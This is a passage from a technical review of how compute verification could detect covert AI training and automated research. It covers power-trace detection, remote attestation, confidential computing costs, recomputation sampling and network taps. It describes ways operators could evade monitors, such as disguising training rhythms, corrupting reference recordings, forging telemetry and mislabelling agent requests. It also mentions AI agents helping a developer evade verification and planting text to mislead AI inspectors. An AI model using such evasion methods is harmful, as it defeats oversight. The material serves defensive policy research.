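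The reference recording is a weak point of the signature check. When Kimpson used a short recording from a single day, the detector flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. If the inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the monitor normally raises alarms whenever that work runs, so they will notice the mistake. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarms. Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the recording and later run known training to check that the alarm still works. The test job should closely resemble the declared work, since a corrupted monitor may still catch obvious training.

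This approach seems best suited to a data center that consistently serves the same few models. A research cluster runs new code every day, and each new kind of job might need its own reference recording. Research agents, by contrast, could match an existing reference perfectly if they run on a model whose inference the operator has declared.

### Does training always cost more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics limits how well an evader can disguise training. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference, because of the backward pass. An evader can spread this energy use over time or do less training, but cannot update the weights without using the extra energy.

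The argument holds for a fixed number of tokens, but telemetry does not count tokens. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second can train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on about 670 tokens a second, or process 2,000 tokens a second in inference. It does the same amount of arithmetic either way and may use a similar amount of energy. High energy use could therefore mean that the chip is training or that many people are using the chatbot.

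To apply the threefold ratio, a verifier would need a reliable token count from another source. Customer bills could provide part of it, but a company's own research agents do not generate bills, and its internal logs are among the things the verifier is trying to check.

The energy needed for one operation also varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation an outside observer could rule out with a perfect power meter. The meter records only total energy:

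E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the average energy costs of each, and E_0 is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced at its most expensive. The hidden work that could fit within that total is at most:

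C_h = [(r_d,max − r_d,min) × C_d + ΔE_0] / r_h,min

The labels "max" and "min" mark the highest and lowest plausible energy use per operation, and ΔE_0 is the uncertainty about overhead. Suppose a declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy and a hidden one uses at least 0.6. If we ignore overhead, the uncertainty across two declared operations is 0.6 units, which is enough to conceal one hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

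Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one. The worst case also assumes that every uncertain quantity has the value that most helps the cheater, which may be impossible in practice. A more realistic schedule still hid at least 0.41 times capacity. The strictest additional checks, which include re-running the declared work, reduced the limit to 0.059 times capacity, equivalent to 590 chips in a cluster of 10,000.

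Total energy is therefore weak evidence of training, and the rhythm of power use is more useful. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange gradients, roughly once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed only two power readings a second.

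The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. But over a full day, the method caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result, because disturbing the schedule makes learning less efficient. This reasoning does not depend on any assumption about tokens.

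The power traces came from a model of a data center, not a real one. Other jobs with a similar cycle also trigger the alarm. The full model included several small training and fine-tuning runs in the background, and the method searched for one dominant run above them. A thousand small experiments run by AI agents would probably look more like that background than like the dominant run.

### Scale and the missing category

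None of the experiments on real hardware used more than eight GPUs in one job, and both studies with current probes used a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the servers have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it on a frontier cluster.

Their data also include no inference services shared by many users at once, which are a large part of what AI companies run. They built their disguises with a standard programming framework, and an evader who can write low-level GPU code might disguise workloads better. They did not test AMD or Huawei GPUs, or the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

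These classifiers sort jobs into training, inference and other work, so research agents fall in the same category as a public chatbot. Larger tests would not fix this, because the classifiers have no category for automated research.

A classifier might pick up indirect signs of automation, such as many short training runs starting at all hours. But engineers have long used simple scripts to run searches overnight, and these could look much the same.

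Classification could still support narrower rules by helping to check a promise that a site runs only inference, or a company's report of how it divides compute between training and inference. It would help less with measuring the balance between internal inference and inference for customers, the indicator most relevant to automated research, because both produce the same kinds of signal.

### Protecting the readings from forgery

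On-chip classification works only if the readings are genuine. This is a reasonable assumption in a rented data center, where the customer controls the job but the cloud provider controls the machine. An owner that runs its own chips could invent readings or replay a recording from a day of permitted work, and a better classifier would not help because its input would still be false.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring an owner requires signed counter readings, a protected way to take them, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write in their paper on covert compute that the tamper-resistant parts of such a system do not yet exist.

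An independent meter can expose some false readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug during 49 jobs, and for ordinary jobs the two rose and fell roughly together. Several disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, raising power use outside the GPU to 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug recorded this activity, which the GPU's counters missed. Using such meters in a data center would require physical access and someone to guard them.

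*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) covers the case in which a verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took, because a GPU busy with other work takes longer. Different puzzles test different resources, including the circuits for matrix multiplication and the GPU's memory. In one experiment on an Nvidia T4, a 7-billion-parameter model running in the background delayed the answers more than a 1.1-billion-parameter model did.

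The delay shows that the chip is in use, but not whether it is running training or inference. Monfared and colleagues present the timings as rough indicators rather than proof. The puzzles also take up computing time and power. The verifier can only send puzzles to GPUs it knows about, so this method cannot reveal chips that the operator has never disclosed.

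## Attestation and workload declarations

Remote attestation lets a verifier check from a distance what a chip is and what software it has loaded. The chip signs a report about its state with a secret key, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the contents with known values. This partly addresses the problem of forged telemetry, because an owner who replaces the monitoring software can no longer hide the change. An operator can also use attestation to support a declaration of what a cluster is running.

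### How remote attestation works

Attestation uses two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number calculated from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

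Nvidia has published only an overview of how its GPUs do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest from messages intercepted between an H100 and its software. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
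2. When the chip starts, code fixed permanently in the silicon launches a chain of firmware, and the chip checks Nvidia's signature on each piece before running it. The chip also hashes the firmware. It combines its secret with some of these hashes to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or its configuration. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the owner cannot replay one.
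5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of reference values and compares them with the hashes. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

The signature check during start-up, called secure boot, blocks unapproved firmware but gives an outsider no evidence that it has done so. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that attestation also requires the chip to keep a private key secret, while secure boot only requires that nobody overwrite a public key. Anyone who extracts the private key can forge the chip's reports.

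Attestation is fast enough to repeat often. In a test described in *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a protected virtual machine together with an Nvidia H200 took about 1.2 seconds.

### What confidential computing protects

The GPU's report identifies its firmware, driver and configuration, but not the AI model or the program that runs it. To identify those, a verifier needs confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter unnoticed.

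Nvidia introduced this feature with its Hopper chips, which include the H100. It works only with a similar feature in the server's central processor, such as Intel's TDX. The central processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the server's operator never holds. The processor also hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the hash. *C8s* (2026) describes a system that combines this signed hash with the GPU's evidence in one report for each server.

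Nvidia designed this protection for cloud tenants, but a verifier could also rely on it to stop a company from changing the software on its own machines after a check.

The protection is broader on newer chips. An H100 encrypts its traffic with the central processor, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it doesn't encrypt its memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink, but sources disagree about its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the memory is encrypted, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that access controls protect it without encryption. They base this on an analysis by Gu and colleagues that examined only the H100. Yin and Wang's own speed measurements on Blackwell are consistent with unencrypted memory but don't settle the question.

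Blackwell servers also attest only part of the system. On a B300 server, a tenant can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, and can see whether the links between them are working. Yin and Wang found that the tenant cannot verify the software that configures the NVLink switches or the routing tables that determine where data goes, so a verifier would have to trust the owner about both.

Confidential computing also disables Nvidia's tools for tracing individual GPU programs, because the tools' readings could leak protected data. A regulator might therefore have to choose between attested software and the most detailed telemetry.

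### What it costs

Two groups have measured how much confidential computing slows Blackwell chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and off. Yin and Wang ran a similar comparison on a B300 server.

| Job | Hardware | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
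| Large matrix multiplication | One B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Inference under heavy load, default software | One B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Inference, default software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, modified software | One B200 | Usually about 1% or less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, well configured | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
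| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Most of the inference slowdown occurs when the server sends work to the GPU or reads results back, while the arithmetic hardly slows down. Asad and Grunseid found that each piece of work takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. One common inference program submits about 185 pieces every time it generates the next token for a batch of requests, which adds more than 2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise take 4.5. Bundling the pieces together removes most of the delay.

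Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange data and must encrypt all of it. If the same loss applied to a training cluster of 10,000 chips, the developer would need between 1,100 and 1,500 more chips to finish on time. But neither group tested more than one server, and Asad and Grunseid expect transfers between servers to be more difficult. All four researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. The low figures for inference look achievable, but they may not hold for frontier training.

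Commercial AI services have been slow to offer this protection for inference. Google and Amazon both sell confidential computing, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock provides attested inference to customers who use a model through its API.

### From attestation to declarations

A workload declaration is an operator's statement of what a cluster is running, made so that someone else can check it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what chips might report to support such a declaration. The paper draws on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

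O'Gara and colleagues describe three kinds of signed report on training and inference. Compute accounting records how much work a chip has done, and workload classification records what kind of job it was. Detailed workload verification would establish facts about the model or its data without revealing either. For example, it could show that the developer ran a certain safety evaluation. In their design for compute accounting, the chip holds a private key and the verifier receives the matching public key before any measurement begins.

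A signature protects a measurement from alteration after the chip has taken it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could still tamper with the meter, disguise the workload or split it among several data centers. They also leave open how to verify training data when each GPU handles only part of it. Their paper presents designs and unsolved problems but reports no experiments.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a more detailed form of attestation, which they call workload certificates. A chip might certify that a developer produced a model with particular code and data, or that a text came from a particular model and prompt. A limited open-source version already exists. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) shows how this can work for inference. The protected hardware signs a hash of the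 program together with a hash of its input and output, and anyone who has the program, input and output can check them against the signed hashes.

A matching hash is useful only if someone has examined the code behind it. Ruiloba Portilla lists three options for this review: an outside auditor, several reviewers inside the company who all sign, or review software that runs in a protected area. An outside auditor is easier for a regulator to trust, but slow.

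### A worked example

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of 32 servers, each with eight Blackwell GPUs, will do nothing for the next month except serve the 100-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples. The protocol below combines published techniques and is an illustration, not a system in use.

Before the month starts, the operator sends the verifier a declaration with three hashes. They cover the code (the virtual machine and the inference program inside it), the model's weights (200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight), and the settings, such as the maximum prompt length. The operator adds a secret random number to the settings before hashing them, because otherwise the verifier could guess likely settings and test each guess. The declaration also lists the identities of all 256 GPUs and the start and end dates. D is the hash of the whole declaration.

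Each server then launches the declared virtual machine, and the CPU hashes its code. The weights are too large to include in that hash, so a small loading program inside the virtual machine hashes them separately and stops if they don't match the declaration. The verifier can rely on this check because the CPU's hash covers the loading program. The loading program also creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory, so it is lost if the server restarts.

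About once an hour, at unpredictable times, the verifier sends each server a new random number n. The server returns a report from its central processor and one from each GPU. The processor's report contains a value R that ties the answer to the declaration:

R = H(n, D, k)

H is the hash function and k is the new public key. The server sends k along with the report, so the verifier can calculate R and check that it matches. The verifier also checks the code against the declared hash and the GPUs against the declared list.

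Finally, the verifier adds the result to a log in which every entry depends on the one before:

L_i = H(L_(i−1), t_i, m_i, r_i)

Here t_i is the time on the verifier's clock, m_i identifies the server and r_i is its set of reports. The server must have signed the reports after the verifier sent n and before the answer arrived, so the verifier knows when they were signed to within seconds. The operator and the verifier both keep a copy of the latest value of L. If either one edits or deletes an old entry, every later value changes and the copies no longer match.

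This log gains 768 entries a day. If each check took 1.2 seconds, a server would spend 29 seconds a day on attestation. Even if checking eight GPUs took eight times as long as checking one, the total would be under four minutes a day.

If the operator tries to load a fine-tuned version of the model, the loading program stops because the hash of the weights is wrong. If the operator removes that check, the hash of the code changes and the next report fails. The operator could also restart a server between checks, use it for 40 minutes of training and then restore the declared software. The next report would contain the correct code hash but a new k, so the log would show a restart that the operator would have to explain. Servers also crash for ordinary reasons, so the verifier would have to decide how many restarts to accept.

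This arrangement could support a rule against weight updates at a particular site. The auditor would have to confirm that the inference program contains no training code and that the settings do not let users supply additional weights with their requests, which some inference programs allow.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report is good evidence that a genuine chip launched particular software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the protected hardware, up-to-date reference values and the manufacturer's attestation service. Even perfect evidence of this kind would leave three questions unanswered.

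Attestation does not reveal the purpose of the work, so research agents on an approved inference cluster would pass every check in the example. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern AI agents in general. The operator could label each request with its sender, and the attested program would record the label accurately. But the label comes from outside the protected area, so a company could give its own agents a customer's label.

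A hash also reveals little about what a general-purpose program is being used for. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether its script translates a menu or trains a model, so declaring a virtual machine that can download and run new scripts reveals little about what it will run. The verifier could require the machine to run only scripts whose hashes appear in the declaration. This is practical for a service that changes its software every few weeks, but AI agents in a research cluster might write thousands of scripts a day, and someone would have to review each one or trust software to do so. A bug in an approved program could also let the operator run other code without changing the hash taken at launch.

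The log covers only the chips on the declared list, so the example log could be perfect even if the operator were using another 64 GPUs next door for research. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared chips in known data centers and hidden data centers as separate problems. In a known data center, permanent secure boot might prevent the owner from deleting a certificate or failing to create one. Finding a hidden data center requires other evidence, such as inspections, whistleblowers or records that track chips from the factory.

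Some researchers want to avoid relying on the AI chips for any evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that records a cluster's network traffic, so that a verifier can later check declared work by recomputing samples of it. The proposal does not cover detecting undeclared chips.

Ansari rates attestation of AI workloads as still requiring research, which seems right for research clusters. Attestation is much easier at a site that runs one reviewed inference program on one fixed model, and most of the parts needed for it already exist.

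### Trust in the manufacturer

Anyone who checks an Nvidia attestation report has to trust Nvidia, which controls the root certificate that identifies genuine chips, the service that lists revoked certificates and the reference values for approved firmware. Someone with the root's private key could certify a fake GPU, and someone who controlled the reference values could approve firmware that misreports what it loads. In the worked example, the verifier would also have to trust Intel, because an Intel processor measures the virtual machine.

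A US regulator checking a US company might accept this. A Chinese inspector would have good reason not to, since the US government might compel Nvidia to cooperate, and an American inspector would have the same worry about chips designed in China. Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the firmware behind Nvidia's reference values. Gu and colleagues found that most parts of the confidential computing system are closed, either inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. A correct hash shows that the firmware is what Nvidia approved, but an outsider cannot find out everything it does.

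One approach is to put verification in a separate device with an open design. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a "guarantee processor" placed beside the AI chip and connected to its data path. It would encrypt and authenticate data and run agreed checks, so that verifiers would not have to trust the rest of the hardware. A protective enclosure around both chips would erase the secret keys and disable the AI chip if it detected tampering. Outside researchers could examine the design for backdoors.

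Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that rival states agree on the simplest possible device, oversee its manufacture, scan finished devices and take apart a random sample. This is more realistic for a small verification device than for a whole GPU. Even so, they list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem.

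Owners also have physical access to their machines, and Baker and colleagues report that researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated hardware security features made by leading companies. Inspections and tamper-evident enclosures would reduce this risk, because an owner would have to tamper with many machines without leaving a trace on any that inspectors later choose to examine. Tamper-evident security cameras could cover the time between inspections.

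Hardware flaws are harder to fix, because manufacturers can update some firmware but usually cannot repair a finished chip. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Developing an alternative would cost far less. Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that $30 million over three years could take their design far enough for industry to continue the work. They doubt that companies would pay for that first stage, because much of the benefit would go to the public, so they want a publicly backed program to do it.

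## Checking declared work by recomputing samples

Recomputation means re-running a random sample of a cluster's declared work to see whether the outputs match the recorded ones. The inspector repeats the arithmetic on other machines, so the check does not rely on the chip's own attestation report. To pass, an operator who lies about a job has to supply inputs and code that produce the recorded result.

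### Snapshots of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied this idea to rules on large training runs. The chip still has one simple task. At random moments, its firmware pauses the job, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and saves a hash of the copy in a location only the firmware can write to. If the owner could predict the timing, they could swap in other weights just beforehand.

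A model's starting values, data and settings determine its final weights almost completely, so a snapshot works like a fingerprint of the run. The owner must also keep a transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. To test a transcript, an inspector picks two neighboring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the later one. The transcript passes if

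‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here W is the later checkpoint, W′ is the inspector's version, the bars denote the distance between them, and ε is a small tolerance. If a transcript has 2,000 such segments and the inspector re-runs 20, the check uses about 1 percent of the original training compute.

The owner can keep the data private during the check. Shavit proposes that the owner first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then load the real files into a small "trusted cluster" that both sides accept. The cluster has no outside connection, and only the result of the check leaves it.

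A capable owner might still disable the snapshots, so inspectors would also examine randomly chosen chips for tampering and read their logs. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 10^25 FLOP on one run over a year. The run occupies at least 314 chips for the whole year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will hold a snapshot from the past month. A randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3 percent chance of holding evidence, and inspecting about 770 chips a year gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, used about a thirtieth as much compute, and detecting a run of that size would require 24,300 inspections.

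The harder problem is a fake transcript, in which the owner describes a permitted run that appears to lead to the same snapshot. Most simply, the owner could claim that the weights were random starting values and training had not begun. Shavit proposes requiring starting values from a known random-number generator, so that an inspector can regenerate them. Owners could also commit to their data and settings before training, when nobody knows which weights the snapshots will capture. Committing to data in advance is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training.

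Shavit built on an earlier method called proof of learning, which researchers have already fooled, and left a provably secure replacement as an open problem. One advantage for inspectors is that the owner must submit the transcript without knowing all the tests they will run.

### Recording traffic on the cables

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that uses no evidence from the chip itself. It is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Cankaya designed the system for rival states that trust none of each other's electronics, and it has to fit onto existing data centers within weeks or months.

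Inspectors would place recording devices (network taps) on the cables that enter and leave a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The tap has fixed circuits and no software to hack. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving.

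The operator stores the traffic itself and a list of what each part contained. Because the verifier already has the hashes, the operator cannot edit the records later. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to an isolated facility inside the data center. Three small clusters there each re-run the computation, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the facility only if all three agree.

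The clusters need fast AI chips, which could be rigged. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small trusted processor send the chips the inputs but not the output that the operator recorded. Without access to that output, a rigged chip has to do the computation to reproduce it.

An operator who can't produce data that matches a hash has failed the check. If the data matches but the recomputed output differs, the cause could be cheating, a false setting in the records or a technical fault. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, because otherwise an operator could avoid consequences by blaming every mismatch on a malfunction.

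This is easier for inference than for training, because the external cables of an inference cluster carry mostly text, while chips that train a model together exchange very large tables of numbers. Monitoring training would require either faster taps or a boundary around the whole training cluster. Stock exchanges already use commercial network taps, but nobody has built the full system. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could find its mistakes.

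### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of records are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

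| Share of records that are false | 100 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly affects how informative a sample is. In Cankaya's example, 300 samples from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day are as informative as 300 from a fleet a thousandth the size. If someone cheats on 0.1 percent of records, a verifier who takes 300 samples a day has a 26 percent chance of catching them on any one day, but repeating the audit for ten days raises the chance to about 95 percent.

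The formula assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If checks miss half of the false records they sample, the probability that 300 samples catch an operator who falsified 1 percent of its records falls from 95 to 78 percent. The formula also assumes that honest records always pass. If 1 percent of honest records failed, an honest operator would fail about 3 checks in 300, as many as an operator who falsified 1 percent of its records would fail if honest records always passed.

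Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated facility, because they prove cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything about the data. They take a lot of computation to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could still produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out with 95 percent confidence that more than 0.028 percent of the declared work is false.

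### Why honest runs can differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each result, and the order can depend on the chip model, the software version and how many requests the GPU processes together.

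*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports the size of these differences for models that convert text into lists of numbers for search. Repeating a run exactly gave identical results. Changing the number of inputs processed together shifted individual values by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and about 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers on a GPU. In one 8-bit format, the shift reached 0.03. These shifts are small, but a chatbot picks one token at a time, and if two candidates are almost equally likely, a small shift can change the choice and all the text that follows.

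A verifier can tolerate small differences and look for larger ones. *DiFR* (2025) compares the tokens the operator recorded with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed. This method can detect when an operator has secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, which would free capacity for other work. It needed at most 300 output tokens to reach an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random sample from the compressed model looked more suspicious than a random sample from the uncompressed one more than 99.9 percent of the time. A version that also compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. A verifier who checks thousands of records a day would also need to know the false-alarm rate, which AUC does not measure.

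The alternative is to remove the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two common inference programs give exactly reproducible results if the operator avoids certain GPU operations and records the right information. That information includes the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests each pass handled. Cankaya then reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs in software, without using those GPUs. If this works at scale, a mismatch would mean that something in the operator's records is wrong, and the verifier would not need to allow a margin of error that a cheater could exploit.

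The emulator is an early prototype that Cankaya has not optimized for speed. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that fully emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original workload. Even at that rate, checking only a sample keeps the total manageable. In the earlier example, a 2,000-token exchange with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 0.4 seconds of chip time at peak speed. Re-running 300 such exchanges with 10,000 times the computation would take about 330 chip-hours, or 14 chips running for a day.

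### How strict the checks must be

Small errors matter if a developer can make good use of whatever the checks miss. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, spent about a week estimating how strict the verification of inference would have to be to slow training substantially. The estimates assume that a developer might keep about 5 percent of its compute in secret data centers. Reinforcement learning makes the task harder, because so much of its computation is inference. Clymer concluded that at least one of three conditions would have to hold:

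- The verifier can account for more than 95 percent of the servers' computation or memory.
- The verifier clears the servers' memory every few minutes.
- The operator can hide less than 0.01 percent of the servers' output from recomputation.

To meet the first condition, a verifier would measure how much chip time or memory the sampled requests need, scale this up to all the declared work, and compare the total with what the servers have. Any capacity left over could be used for hidden work. In the power-meter calculations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strictest set of checks left 5.9 percent of capacity unexplained in the worst case, narrowly failing to meet the condition.

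Clearing memory would erase any undeclared model. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces, which a server can return quickly only if it has stored them. Clymer suspected that frequent clearing might be impractical, and Cankaya's timings support this. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their built-in drives would take hours, so servers that had to do this every few minutes would have no time left to serve customers.

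Clymer says that with current prototypes, around 1 percent of output could come from an undeclared model without arousing suspicion. The third condition is about a hundred times stricter. If 0.01 percent of output were falsely declared, a verifier would need about 30,000 exact checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. That number is manageable, so the difficulty is making the checks exact, and bit-exact recomputation seems the most promising way to do that.

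Clymer first wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had demonstrated any of the three. In a later note he wrote that it was feasible to develop them on short notice, and he expected prototypes of some within months. He singled out recomputing outputs and proof of memory (a way of meeting the first condition) as probably workable.

These thresholds depend on current training methods. Clymer guessed that developers would need at least a year to find ways around them, but wrote that "all bets are off" if AI systems are inventing new algorithms quickly. This is a serious weakness in a tool for restraining automated research, because the agents it is meant to slow could help a developer evade it.

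### One of six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that states could use to verify an AI agreement. Recomputation belongs to the third layer, where it complements sensors that measure power use and other physical signals. The sensors show roughly how much work the chips did, and recomputation shows whether the declared work is real. Cankaya's design combines recomputation with the network taps of the second layer.

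| Layer | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chip | Probably possible to circumvent for now; may require replacing insecure chips |
| 2. Network taps | Probably possible to circumvent for now; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| 3. Physical sensors and recomputation | Probably possible to circumvent for now; needs sensors, secured clusters and better tests for fake records |
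| 4. Whistleblower programs | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
| 5. Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| 6. National intelligence | Already practiced by states; effectiveness unclear |

A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, but only the three that rely on people could be used by a government soon. Those three also make the technical layers harder to cheat, because faking records or tampering with chips usually takes many people, any of whom might reveal it.

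Automated research weakens that protection. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If AI agents do most of the work, a company could break an agreement with far fewer human accomplices. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to train AI engineers to refuse work that would break an agreement, and to report it, though they note that someone could remove this training. With fewer human witnesses, verification would have to rely more on the technical layers, which are the least ready.

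### What an inspector could learn about automated research

Recomputation could provide better evidence of purpose than power readings or attestation. Each sampled request includes the model's input and output text, so software in the isolated facility could examine what an agent was doing. If 120 of 300 sampled requests came from research agents, the verifier could estimate that such agents make up 40 percent of all requests, give or take about 6 percentage points. A larger sample, weighted by how much computation each request used, could show how a company divides its inference between research and customers.

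Inspectors could similarly sample snapshots from experiments to learn what kinds the cluster runs and roughly how much of its time they take. Shavit's scheme requires transcripts even for small runs, because a snapshot of part of a model's weights does not reveal how large the run was. Catching one particular small run would take a huge number of inspections. But a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP together use as much chip time as one run of 10^25 FLOP, so they leave about as many snapshots.

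Someone still has to judge what counts as research. That might require examining an agent's whole session, because a company could split a project into requests that each look ordinary. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors that read the records in isolation and release only a short verdict. It is an open question how well these inspectors would resist text planted in the records to mislead them.

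Work on a research cluster is also hard to recompute because the code changes constantly, and an exact match requires the right software version and settings for every job. Cankaya has demonstrated the emulator on a 4-billion-parameter model running inference, which is very different from a cluster full of training experiments. Recomputation, like attestation, does not detect undeclared data centers.

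Baker and colleagues mention rules on expensive algorithmic experiments as one way to gain time, though with major drawbacks. Recomputation could help check compliance with such a rule if it limited the total compute used for experiments and defined them by features visible in a transcript, such as repeated short runs with different training methods. A rule covering only experiments chosen by AI agents would be harder to check, because the transcript of a training run may not show who or what chose to run it.

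## Metering computation on the chip

To enforce a limit on total compute, a regulator needs a reliable count of it. A meter counts how much computation a chip has done, while a classifier infers what kind of job the chip is running. Both can use the same readings, but a meter's count doesn't identify the job. A total of 10^21 FLOP could come from training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

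The two main ways to build a meter are to reuse counters that Nvidia already puts on its chips and to add a separate processor in a sealed enclosure.

### Counters already on the chip

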